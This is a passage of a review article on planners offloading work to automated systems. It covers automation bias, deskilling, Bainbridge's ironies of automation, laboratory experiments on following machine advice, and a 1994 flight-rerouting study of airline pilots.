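# Cognitive offloading from human planners to automated systems: benefits, deskilling and loss of oversight

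## What planners hand to software, and the terms used to study it

Cognitive offloading means using something external, such as a list, a tool or a program, to reduce the mental work of a task. Planners, who work out what an organisation should do next, did this with wall charts and card indexes long before they had computers. Planning software takes over more of the work. It often selects the information a planner sees and draws up the plans, leaving the planner to choose between them or only to approve one. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have worried about such arrangements since at least the early 1980s. The software often improves the plans, but planners may lose the skill of making them, and with it the ability to tell when the software has produced a bad one.

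### The parts of a planning job

For example, a dispatcher at a parcel depot might plan the next day's rounds for thirty vans. She gathers the orders, driver sick calls, road closures and weather forecast, then uses them to predict problems, such as a market street that is impassable before noon or two vans that are too small for their loads. She sketches a few ways of dividing up the town, chooses one and sends each driver a route. Software can take over any part of this work. It can collect the orders and closures, predict delays, compute thousands of possible rounds and keep the best three, and send the routes to the drivers' phones.

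Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided work like the dispatcher's into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Each stage can be automated to a different degree, so the depot might collect its data with no human help while the dispatcher still reads the routes out over the phone. Parasuraman and his colleagues wanted to give designers an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far, and they warned that automation changes people's work rather than merely replacing it.

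The degrees matter most at the third stage. A program can show the dispatcher every workable set of rounds, a shortlist of three, or a single plan for her to approve. It can also send that plan out unless she objects within ten minutes, or send it and inform her afterwards. Critics object that on scales like this one, every gain in automation counts as a loss of human control, though it need not be one. A map that recalculates the rounds each time she drags a stop from one van to another does a lot of arithmetic for her and gives her more control than she had on paper.

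Someone must come up with alternatives before anyone can choose among them. When software does this, it is usually called option generation. The option set is the handful of alternatives the planner considers, rather than all that exist. Military planners call one complete proposed plan a course of action. Information filtering happens earlier, when software determines which data reach the planner and in what order. A dispatcher who picks from three computed plans on the basis of a computed summary still formally makes the decision, but software has already determined much of it.

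### Why people offload, and how far

The standard definition of cognitive offloading, from Risko and Gilbert's *Cognitive Offloading* (2016), is the use of physical action to make a task less mentally demanding. This is broad enough to include tilting one's head to read a rotated picture as well as setting a phone reminder for an appointment. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for delegating cognitive tasks to external systems or other people, which is closer to what planners do.

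Offloading saves effort and often improves the result, because a program retains details such as road closures and can compare more combinations in a second than a dispatcher could in a week. It also frees attention for other work. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025) argues that trainee doctors who hand rote tasks to AI have more working memory for demanding ones, but raises concern about trainees who also hand over demanding tasks, such as clinical reasoning. People decide what to offload partly by judging how well they would manage unaided, which they can overestimate or underestimate.

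The useful distinction is which part of the work people hand over. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), a paper on learners who use AI assistants, treats offloading as harmless in itself and is concerned only with handing over the thinking that a task is meant to build. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) makes a similar distinction using Shaw and Nave's term *cognitive surrender*, which means adopting a machine's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. On this account, a student who uses a calculator is offloading, because she hands over the arithmetic but still works through the problem herself, whereas a student who pastes in a chatbot's solution hands over the problem as well.

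Planners who choose from a generated list don't fit either description well. The dispatcher scrutinises the three plans, perhaps for half an hour, which is more than surrender. But she did not lay out the problem, so comparing her to someone using a calculator overstates her contribution. Whether a planner in her position still understands the structure of the problem probably depends on what other work she does.

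### The errors and the losses

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated output instead of checking for oneself, even when other evidence contradicts it. Laboratory experiments have measured it in several settings. Following a program is mostly sensible if it beats a dispatcher's own judgement nine times in ten, but reliance becomes bias when it replaces checking. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues that describes automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking" and distinguishes two kinds of mistake that result.

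In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a dispatcher sends a heavy van across a bridge because the route program has no record of a new weight limit, although the council's notice is in her inbox. In a commission error, the person follows a wrong recommendation despite available evidence against it, as when the dispatcher approves a route along the coast road although the radio has been reporting floods there all morning. According to Bengio and colleagues, people follow bad advice because they overlook signs that something is wrong or regard the machine as a better judge than themselves. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, connect a related term, complacency, with having several things to do at once, when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention.

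Other terms describe what happens to the person over months and years. Deskilling is losing a skill because software now does the work that kept it in practice. For example, a dispatcher who drew up rounds by hand for a decade, then spent five years approving the software's rounds, can no longer draw them up in an afternoon. Non-acquisition of skill is never learning it, as with her successor, who joined after the software arrived and has never divided up a town. Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025), in *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, call this second process "upskilling inhibition", and other medical writers call it "never-skilling". The two problems need different remedies, since a refresher course may bring back the older dispatcher's skill, but her successor would have to learn it from the beginning. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* adds mis-skilling, in which a person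 learns the system's mistakes as good practice, and notes that this can happen at any stage of a career.

Natali and colleagues stress that AI can also shift a profession's skills towards supervising and validating, and that a system built as a tutor can strengthen skills, so deskilling is not inevitable. They found that some papers treat over-reliance as the cause of deskilling and others as its consequence. Both could easily be true, because a planner who relies on the program gets less practice, which gives her more reason to rely on it.

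People are out of the loop when they are so removed from a running task that they are slow or unable to take it over. This can happen even when their skills are intact. For example, if a route program crashes at eleven in the morning, a dispatcher who could have planned the whole day herself may need an hour to find out where her vans are.

All of these are relevant to human oversight. In practice, the term means a person's ability, and not only their formal authority, to notice a system's errors and stop or correct them. European Union law also gives it a legal meaning. The dispatcher has the authority to refuse a plan as long as her screen has a "reject" button, but she can oversee the system only if she can tell when to press it and has an alternative to the plan.

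### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge's short paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is the classic explanation of why automation produces these problems together. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about industrial process control, with some examples from the flight deck, but most of her reasoning concerns what people gain from practice.

She began with the designer, who may see the operator as unreliable and inefficient and try to remove him from the system. But designers also make errors, which can cause operating problems. They can only automate what they know how to automate, so the operator is left with an arbitrary set of tasks that nobody chose with a human in mind. His two main tasks are to monitor the automatic system and to take over, or call somebody who can, when it is not working.

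Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. After a long spell of watching, an operator who once controlled the plant smoothly may handle it like a beginner and set it swinging around its target. He cannot then easily tell whether the fault or his own clumsy correction is causing the swings. The lost skill matters more because people take over when something has already gone wrong, which is when the job calls for unusual actions and more skill than average.

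Bainbridge argued that knowledge also depends on practice. People recall what they use often, and they come to understand a process only by acting on it and seeing what follows. They retain little from classroom teaching without practice. She concluded that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, and that later operators could not be expected to have those skills.

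Operators also need to know what the process is doing and what it is likely to do next. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. By the time they took over, they had formed predictions and tentative decisions as well as seen the readings. Somebody called in suddenly from outside has had no chance to do this and must act on minimal information. This lack of current knowledge is the out-of-the-loop problem as an operator experiences it.

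Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers can require the operator to keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge's deepest objection concerns checking the computer's decisions. The owners installed the computer because it decides faster than the operator and weighs more factors by more exact criteria, so the operator cannot verify its reasoning as it runs and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. But if they chose the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the job, the operator's sense of what is acceptable is a poor standard for judging its decisions. Bainbridge called this an impossible task.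 The operator is left with monitoring and rare emergencies, the two duties for which people out of practice are least prepared.

She suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or practise on simulators, although a simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen. She also suggested that designers make the computer reach its decisions by methods, and at a pace, that a person can follow, even if this makes it less efficient. These remedies cost money, and the most reliable systems may require the most spending on training even though they rarely need an operator to step in.

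The half-hour limit on watching a dial matters less to a planner at a desk, such as a dispatcher who has all afternoon, and Bainbridge herself thought that people free of time pressure could be impressive problem solvers. Her points about knowledge apply to planners almost unchanged. She observed that a person who follows a computer's advice gets no practice in being "intelligent". She also wondered how much an operator would learn from a display so clear that he never had to think about it, and planning software aims for that kind of clarity.

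### A reviewer limited by the list

Bainbridge's operator watches the whole process, but a planner who reviews generated options does not. A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates the size of this further handicap.

Let *q* be the probability that the best set of rounds is missing from the program's list. Let *r* be the probability that the dispatcher picks the best set when the list does contain it. She chooses only from the list, so the probability that she ends up with the best set is

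(1 − *q*) × *r*.

With *q* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.95, this comes to 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. If she never made a mistake in choosing, *r* would be 1 and the figure would rise only to 0.80. Better training in how to compare plans, a second reviewer and an on-screen warning about automation bias could therefore add at most four percentage points between them, because they don't improve the list itself. Halving *q* to 0.1, with *r* still at 0.95, would give 0.855.

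A dispatcher can miss the best plan without being biased. Even if she weighs every listed plan with perfect care and has no evidence against any of them, she still misses it a fifth of the time, and nothing on her screen shows that it was left out.

The calculation is crude. It overstates the risk by counting anything short of the best plan as a failure, when the second-best may delay the depot by only ten minutes. It is also not an argument against the software, because a dispatcher who would find the best plan unaided only six times in ten does better with the list. But the calculation may understate the risk on some days, because *q* is unlikely to stay at 0.2 every day. Automated systems tend to be brittle, meaning that they fail in situations their designers did not foresee, so the best plan is most likely to be missing on the day of a flood or street festival.

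The formula also assumes that the dispatcher can only pick from the list. In practice she may be able to override the system, which means replacing or changing what it recommended. Let *s* be the probability that, when the best plan is missing, she works it out herself and uses it. Her chance of ending up with the best plan then rises by *q* × *s*. With *s* = 0.5, it rises from 0.76 to 0.86, well above what she could achieve by picking with perfect attention. But *s* depends on her ability to make a plan from nothing, a skill she does not practise by approving other plans. On four days in five the best plan is on the list and *s* does not affect the result, so the depot could take a long time to notice a drop in *s*.

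## Laboratory experiments on following automated advice

Bainbridge argued from her knowledge of control rooms. In the 1990s, psychologists working with NASA began to measure how often people follow incorrect advice from a machine. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, reports their best-known experiment. Students did a simplified version of a pilot's job, some with a computer aid and some without.

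### A flight task with and without an aid

Eighty undergraduates each sat at a screen with four panels. In one panel they used a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map, and another when any of four gauges went into the red. Each student flew eight trials of about eight minutes and had to respond to 100 events in total.

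For half of the students, the fourth panel held an automated aid that announced events and told them what to press. Skitka writes in *Automation*, a report to NASA on the same work, that the experimenters told this group that the aid could miss events or give wrong directions, but that the gauges and map were always accurate. A student in doubt could therefore check the aid against the gauges and map on the same screen.

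The aid gave no prompt for six events and a wrong instruction for six others. Students with the aid made omission errors, missing an average of 2.44 of the six unprompted events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Students with the aid also made commission errors, following an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

But the aid also helped on the 88 events that it handled correctly, where students who had it made 83 correct responses and the others made 72. On the other twelve events, students with the aid made about six fewer correct responses. Their total over all 100 events was still higher, at 88.7 compared with 83.7, so they were right to want the aid. They would have scored about 95 if they had used it on the 88 and checked the instruments on the other twelve. However, the aid did not free attention for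 other work. Its users tracked the target no better than the others and found the session just as difficult.

### Pilots, second crew members and accountability

In an early simulator study of trained pilots by Mosier and colleagues, an automated checklist advised crews to shut down the engine that was not on fire. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that 75% of the pilots using the automated checklist shut down that engine, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist.

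In a later simulation of flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, the cockpit's warning display showed a false engine-fire message. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators would show a real fire. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that virtually all the pilots shut down an engine anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

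*Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) studied professional pilots in modern cockpits and found that the more experienced ones were more prone to omission errors. Experience may have a different effect in other fields, since less experienced radiologists seem more likely to follow wrong AI advice. The study also made some pilots accountable for their performance, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but an employer can't create that feeling just by telling someone they are responsible.

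In the one direct comparison, working with a second person made no significant difference to either kind of error. Skitka had 144 students do the flight task with the aid, 48 of them alone and the rest in pairs. The co-pilots had to solve 75 multiplication problems as well as watch the instruments, so the experiment did not test a colleague whose only job is to check. But it does resemble most offices, where the second reviewer also has other work.

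The same experiment tested some simpler remedies. Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions had no effect, nor did telling students that they must verify them. Explaining the two kinds of error and how to avoid them reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not reduce omission errors, perhaps because people can check a false instruction but get no cue when the aid gives no instruction.

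### What happens as more stages are automated

These experiments compared having an aid with having none, or varied the conditions around it, but designers more often have to choose how much of a job to automate. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the best-known generalisation about this choice in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. It holds that a higher degree of automation (DOA) improves performance while the system works and worsens it when the system fails, just as a taller tree has further to fall.

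The generalisation comes from a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that Onnasch led in 2014. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. A higher degree meant automating more of the four stages that Parasuraman and colleagues had distinguished, or automating one stage more fully. The experiments measured different things in different units, so the meta-analysis used rankings. It calculated a correlation that is +1 if more automation always goes with a higher score, −1 if it always goes with a lower one and 0 if there is no consistent relation.

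| As the degree of automation rises | Average correlation | Experiments with data |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | +0.51 | 16 |
| Performance when people must take over after a breakdown | −0.34 | 9 |
| Workload as people rate it | −0.24 | 12 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 | 11 |

The first result is fairly solid, but the others are weaker. Workload fell in six experiments, rose in two and did not change in four. Situation awareness, or knowing what is going on in the task and what is likely to happen next, got worse in five experiments, stayed the same in four and improved in two.

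The most important result for planners concerns the step from analysing information to selecting an action, as when a program that only predicted delays starts to propose the rounds. In the six experiments that included this step, the correlation with routine performance rose to +0.68, and the correlation with performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. The suggested explanation is that people who still choose the action must keep working out the situation, so they understand it when the automation stops. This fits Bainbridge's view that people learn a process by acting on it. The evidence is thin, however, because the −0.90 figure appears to rest on only two of the six experiments, judging by the correlations listed for each.

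Most of the 18 experiments also used students. Jamieson and Skraaning tested expert operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator and did not find the predicted trade-off (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2020). Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment did not properly test for it. Until somebody runs a test that both sides accept, it is safer to treat the trade-off as established for novices in simplified tasks and as plausible for experts.

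### Cognitive surrender to a chatbot

The aids in these experiments did one narrow job, whereas a chatbot will answer almost any question and explain its answer fluently, so its user may never start working on the problem. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured how often people adopt chatbots' answers. They ran three main experiments and a small online replication, with 1,372 participants in total.

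Participants answered seven puzzles from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions invite a quick wrong answer. In a well-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult a version of ChatGPT beside each question. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short justification each time.

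In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult the chatbot, which they did on slightly more than half of the questions. When they consulted it, they adopted its answer 93% of the time if it was right and 80% if it was wrong. People working alone answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. With the chatbot available, accuracy was 71.0% on questions where it was right and 31.5% where it was wrong. Access to the chatbot raised people's confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, and confidence did not fall significantly among those who happened to get more of the faulty answers.

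The 80% figure overstates the harm, because the chatbot's wrong answers were ones that people tend to reach by themselves, and people working alone got more than half of the answers wrong. The 14-point drop in scores on questions where the chatbot was wrong is a better measure. Averaged over right and wrong advice, people with the chatbot scored about 51%, slightly better than those without it, even though half of its advice was wrong.

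The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds for each question. Among people who used the chatbot regularly, the limit lowered accuracy from 80.0% to 71.3% when the chatbot was right and from 20.4% to 12.1% when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave found no reliable sign that hurried people became worse at telling good advice from bad. When the chatbot was right, its hurried regular users still scored far higher than hurried people who worked alone.

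In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and found out immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong answers they received, compared with 20% in the control group. This is the most encouraging result of the three, although the effect of the money cannot be separated from that of the feedback. Few planners get feedback like this. For example, a dispatcher cannot see how rejected rounds would have turned out, because nobody drives them.

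The incentives also improved people's unaided reasoning. On a question without the chatbot, accuracy was 64% in the rewarded group and 42% in the control group. With faulty advice available, the rewarded group resisted it more often and scored 46%, while the control group scored 31%. But the rewarded group's accuracy fell further from its unaided level, by about 19 points compared with 12.

### When deferring is sensible

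These people arguably did nothing wrong, because following a machine that is usually right is a good policy even if it sometimes leads to errors. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender can be the best choice in some settings. Shaw says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Is AI Changing How We Make Decisions?* that the next question is when it is adaptive.

A calculation shows how strong the objection is. Suppose a dispatcher and a program each answer the same yes/no question, such as whether a van can finish its round by five o'clock. The program is right 95% of the time and the dispatcher 80%, and their errors are independent. The expected numbers in 100 such decisions are as follows.

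| | Dispatcher right | Dispatcher wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Program right | 76 | 19 |
| Program wrong | 4 | 1 |

They disagree in 19 + 4 = 23 cases, and the program is right in 19 of those, or 83%. If all she knows is that they disagree, she should defer. She gets 95 decisions right if she always defers and 80 if she always trusts herself.

A dispatcher who always defers catches none of the program's five errors, even though she had the right answer in four of those cases. The depot would get the same results without her. Although each decision to defer is sensible, always deferring leaves the program without oversight.

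If she kept her own answer whenever the program disagreed, she would correct four decisions and spoil 19, so she needs some way to tell which are which, such as ringing the driver or looking up yesterday's times. Checking the disagreements is better than deferring to the program if the check gives the right answer more than 83% of the time. If it is right 90% of the time, her total rises to 76 + 0.9 × 23, or about 97. She has to make only 23 of these checks, but to find out which 23, she has to work out her own answer to all 100 questions, which is the effort the program was supposed to save her.

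The answer can also depend on how bad each error is. The calculation counts all errors equally, but sending an overweight van across a weak bridge is far worse than needlessly sending it the long way round. With these figures, when she and the program disagree, she should refuse its advice if wrongly following it would be more than about five times as bad as wrongly refusing it, even though the program is probably right.

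The assumption of independent errors favors her. If the program tends to get the same questions wrong as she does, as the chatbot did by design, the two will often agree on a wrong answer, and no disagreement will prompt her to look again.

The objection does not excuse the students in the flight task. They knew that the gauges were always right and that the aid was sometimes wrong, so following the aid when the two disagreed was a mistake. The objection is stronger for the people with the chatbot. They could check its answers only against their own reasoning, and without feedback they could not learn that it was wrong half the time.

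### A mental shortcut or too much trust

Researchers disagree about why people follow the aid when they shouldn't. Mosier and Skitka regard automation bias mainly as a mental shortcut that people take to save effort, since reading the aid's message is easier than scanning four gauges. Parasuraman and Manzey trace it to over-trust, meaning more trust in the system than its performance warrants. A person taking the shortcut never looks at the contrary evidence, whereas someone who over-trusts the aid may look at it and still follow the aid.

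The flight task gives some support to each. The aid gave correct directions 94% of the time, but its users estimated about 82% on average. Over-trust is a poor explanation for why they followed an aid they underrated. However, students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions obeyed fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44), which suggests that trust affected whether they obeyed. But they gave these estimates after the session, and students who had noticed false instructions would naturally report more of them.

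Jovchevski and colleagues suggest that the two accounts are right about different cases. They call it weak automation bias when a person follows the system without checking easily available evidence, and strong automation bias when the person follows it despite having taken in contrary evidence.

Their example of the weak kind is an experiment by Lyell and colleagues, in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs with computer support. Wrong advice led to more errors, partly because the students looked up less of the information that would have shown it was wrong. For the strong kind, they cite Rosbach and colleagues, who asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue samples with and without AI assistance. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts adopted AI advice that contradicted their own assessment. The change improved the estimate 29 times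 and made a correct estimate wrong 38 times.

An anonymous reviewer of Jovchevski and colleagues' article suggested that the pathologists may have been reasonable to defer to the AI if they were unsure of themselves and it had a good record. The researchers answer that trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do, regardless of how confident the person feels. They imagine a loan officer who thinks an applicant with irregular earnings is probably creditworthy but isn't confident. An AI system labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the system's training data contain too few gig workers, but he defers because it has usually been accurate. If the decision turns out to be wrong, they say, we can fairly call it biased.

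The example is convincing because the loan officer ignored a specific reason to think the system unreliable in this case. He would have made the same mistake if the applicant had gone on to default. A wrong decision alone doesn't show too much trust, since a dispatcher who defers in all 23 disagreements will be wrong in four of them without trusting the program too much.

According to Jovchevski and colleagues, the two kinds of bias also differ morally. They consider weak bias a form of negligence, because the person ought to have looked and other people bear the risk. This applies only if the person could reasonably be expected to look. An operator with an impossible workload is not biased in their sense, and the blame lies elsewhere. They also exclude people who follow a system to protect themselves, such as the Canadian judges and lawyers who doubted risk-assessment tools but preferred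 to use them because the tools made their decisions less risky for themselves.

A person who shows strong bias has looked at the evidence, so she is not negligent. They object that she treats the system's output as more authoritative than her own judgement, although she has the evidence to see that it is wrong. They argue that this conflicts with her duty to exercise human judgement when the stakes are high. They also argue that it undermines her autonomy, because she acts against her own beliefs and may gradually stop regarding herself as entitled to decide. The argument about duty seems more important for planners, because their mistakes mostly affect other people.

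### Committing to an answer before seeing the advice

If people can catch errors only when they have an answer of their own, an interface could require one before showing the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this idea in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment with 199 people. They compared ordinary AI advice, accompanied by explanations, with three designs meant to make people think, one of which showed the AI's suggestion only after the person had made a choice. These designs reduced over-reliance on the AI, but people gave the worst ratings to the ones that reduced it most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

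Newer experiments suggest that forming an answer before seeing advice helps only if people are willing to stick to it. The 38 spoiled estimates in the pathology experiment came from experts who had first answered correctly. In a trust game run by Klingbeil and colleagues, which Jovchevski and colleagues also describe, players judged whether a partner would cooperate before they received any advice. Among those who thought the partner very likely to let them down, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% did so when they received advice to cooperate that was labelled as coming from an AI. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect.

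Designers also have to decide how much effort to demand from users. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface for asking an AI about research papers, in which readers must engage with the evidence for each claim before accepting the answer. Its developers concluded from users' comments that they had probably made it too burdensome. People work around or abandon a system that makes checking too hard, but their behaviour doesn't change if it demands too little.

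For a planner, committing first would mean sketching a plan before opening the program's version. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) gives some idea of what planners might miss without such a sketch. The researchers asked 200 people to plan four events, including a staff retreat and a camping trip, and offered them AI-written advice with one key step removed. People took the advice for 81% of the plans. Advised plans covered 55% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 27% for unadvised plans. But only 15% of advised plans included the removed step, compared with 30% of unadvised plans. Participants chose whether to take the advice, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. More than half of the advised plans were very close to the AI's text, which suggests that many people were editing the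 AI's plan rather than making their own.

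## The flight-planning experiment: what pilots considered when a computer proposed the route

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots to reroute flights around storms, using software that did more of the work for some pilots than for others. We can learn more about professional planners from this older experiment than from amateurs planning a camping trip with a chatbot, who have little at stake, because it recorded the alternatives the pilots considered as well as the plans they chose.

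### Three versions of one tool

Airliners rarely follow their original route exactly. When storms move, runways close or passengers fall ill, the crew, air traffic controllers and the airline's dispatchers have to agree on a change. They pick a path through a network of navigation points joined by fixed routes, weighing fuel, time, safety and comfort. A large storm can leave them with a huge number of workable paths.

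The researchers built a program called the Flight Planning Testbed. One screen showed a map of the United States with the current weather and a one-hour forecast. The other listed the legs of a route with their altitudes, winds and turbulence, and compared up to four routes on fuel, time and distance. In every version, the computer calculated the fuel, the arrival time and the best altitudes for any route the pilot put on the screen.

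Ten pilots had only a sketching tool and drew their routes by clicking on one navigation point after another. Another ten could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within those limits. The last ten had both tools, but the computer also showed them, unprompted, a route that avoided all predicted turbulence and rain at the start of each case. The versions therefore differed mainly at the third of the four stages of automation, where someone has to come up with options and select one.

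The pilots came from eight major airlines and had flown an average of 9,300 hours commercially. They spent about half of a three-hour session learning the tool, then worked through the same four cases in the same order, thinking aloud. The experimenters told pilots who received a route they hadn't requested that they could accept it, keep the original or develop their own. How well a pilot did had no apparent relation to flying or computer experience.

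### Drawing a route one leg at a time

In the first case, a line of thunderstorms lay across the route of a flight from Portland to Northbrook, near Chicago. All 30 pilots chose to go north of it. In each of the two groups with computed routes, nine of the ten pilots took the computer's path, which passed close to the storm. Only two of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes chose that path, and six chose one that stayed farther north.

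The groups also differed in the routes they considered. Layton and colleagues counted going north of a storm as one class of route and going south as another. Four of the ten sketchers worked out routes of both classes in detail, and none of the other 20 pilots did.

The explanation is that drawing a route made pilots look closely at the map when choosing a leg. A sketcher who had reached a navigation point coded DPR had to choose between turning towards the destination and continuing north of the storm for longer. He zoomed in to decide, and the enlarged map showed that the direct turn cut close to the forecast storm. Pilots making the choice with this map in front of them began to wonder what would happen if the forecast was wrong. One said he wanted to see how much farther north he could go.

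Most pilots with a computed route never faced that choice. They saw on the national map that the route cleared the storm, checked the fuel and arrival time, and accepted it. They had at least as much information as the sketchers, and nine or ten pilots in every group looked at the radar picture. But the sketchers used the map to decide where to go next, while the others used it to check a finished route for problems. Layton and colleagues call "overreliance" a shallow label for this, because a designer can't tell from it what to change.

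No pilot chose a bad route in this case, but two of the sketchers, out of caution, left the original track later than they should have, which wasted fuel. The researchers had predicted in general terms that a computed route would make pilots think less about uncertainty in the forecast, but they failed to notice that this applied to their own first case. They remark that they had behaved like the pilots who received routes they had not asked for.

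### Where the computer helped

In the second case, a flight from Oakland to Joliet, Illinois, met a solid line of storms that a pilot could pass on either side. The southern route was tempting because the storm there looked smaller, but that route had headwinds, while the northern one had tailwinds. Four of the ten pilots in the sketching group went south, which used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Nine of the ten pilots who could request a route went north, as did all ten who received one without asking.

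Three of the sketchers had not opened the wind map, so they did not know about the headwinds. Seven of the ten pilots in the on-request group had not opened it either, but they avoided the penalty because the computer gave them a northern route. Their results alone would suggest that they were better planners than the sketchers who went south, but they knew no more about the wind.

According to AVweb's *NASA Tests Flight Planning Software*, NASA and Alaska Airlines tested a cockpit program that updates its recommended route every 60 seconds. In early evaluations, it saved an average of 400 to 500 pounds of fuel and four minutes per flight. Savings like these are a good reason to install such software, and an airline that gave it up to keep its pilots thinking about headwinds would lose that fuel and time.

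### A poor route that pilots had checked

The researchers built the third case around a weakness in their program, which treated the forecast as fact. A flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio met thunderstorms scattered over a wide area. Some reached 43,000 feet, but the aircraft could climb only to 33,000. With its limits set to no turbulence and no rain, the computer proposed an eastern route through a gap between two severe storms in Texas. The forecast map showed an open gap, but summer storms in Texas are notoriously changeable, and the two could have merged around the aircraft. A western route had some turbulence but was the better choice.

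One sketcher chose the eastern route. So did three pilots in the on-request group and four in the group that received it unasked.

At least three of these four pilots did not simply do what the computer told them, although it looks that way, because the record of what the pilots explored rules it out. The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group worked out more than one class of route in detail.

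| | Sketching only | Route on request | Route proposed unasked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, Portland to Northbrook | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Case 2, Oakland to Joliet | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Case 3, Cheyenne to San Antonio | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Case 4, Albuquerque to New Orleans | 6 | 5 | 9 |

In the third case, nine of the ten pilots for whom the computer proposed a route unasked explored an alternative to it. This probably makes them look slightly more thorough than they were, since the computer had already drawn one route and they needed to add only one more. Still, most of them clearly did not regard the choice of route as settled.

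Several pilots made the same mistake. They noted the computer's eastern route, then produced the western one, either by sketching it or by relaxing the limits. They opened the turbulence display, saw moderate turbulence at some altitudes over the last third of the western route, and rejected it. They couldn't think of another plausible route, so they went back to the computer's. They never tested the eastern route in a similar way by asking what would happen if the storms on either side of it grew.

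One of these pilots compared the eastern route with the original on fuel and turbulence before he looked at any weather. He then sketched a western route but dropped it because turbulence was predicted up to 29,000 feet. In the debriefing, he said he would prefer that western route to the plan he had selected. A pilot in the on-request group ran into much the same turbulence problem and solved it by raising the altitude of one leg. He chose the western route and said he might have to modify it later.

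These pilots had the skill and tools to produce a better plan, and some had one on the screen. They went wrong when they compared the routes, because they rejected the alternative for any fault and then accepted the computer's route because it was the one left. Psychologists call this strategy elimination by aspects, in which a person discards options on one criterion at a time instead of weighing each option as a whole. People also do this without computers, but a proposal already on the screen gives them a default to accept once they have rejected the alternatives.

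The sketcher who chose the eastern route used the same strategy on a smaller scale. At each navigation point he asked which of the next points was farther from the nearest storm. He had zoomed in on the forecast around Denver, which showed storms south of Pueblo, so he turned east. For such an early leg he needed the current weather map, which showed no storms there. Each step looked sensible, but together they took him into the gap between the two Texas storms. He too said afterwards that the western route was clearly better. Drawing the route leg by leg, which had made pilots more careful in the first case, kept him from comparing the eastern and western routes.

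Other sketchers also struggled. Two needed six attempts each to settle on a route, and one went east around the entire storm system, using 24% more fuel than the western route. The figure of one in ten leaves him out because it counts only those who chose the poor route, so it overstates how well the sketchers did.

The fourth case was simpler, with a single storm near Dallas. The northern route saved about 2% in fuel and three minutes, but the storm was drifting toward it, and pilots normally pass a storm on its upwind side. Seven of the pilots who were given a route without asking for one went north, compared with five in each of the other groups, a difference that could easily be chance. A third of all the pilots went south, and most of them apparently thought the extra safety was worth the fuel. Layton and colleagues found no objective way to judge who was right, and concluded that planners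 need tools for making their own routes even when the computer supplies some.

### What groups of ten can show

Layton and colleagues report no significance test for the third case, where the counts were one, three and four pilots out of ten. A short calculation shows that the differences between these counts are not statistically significant.

Take the sketchers and the pilots with an unasked route, 20 people in all, of whom five chose the eastern route. If the version of the tool made no difference, any five of the 20 were equally likely to be the ones who chose it. There are 15,504 ways to pick five people from 20, and in 2,352 of them the sketchers include at most one of the five. The probability is therefore

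2,352 ÷ 15,504 ≈ 0.15.

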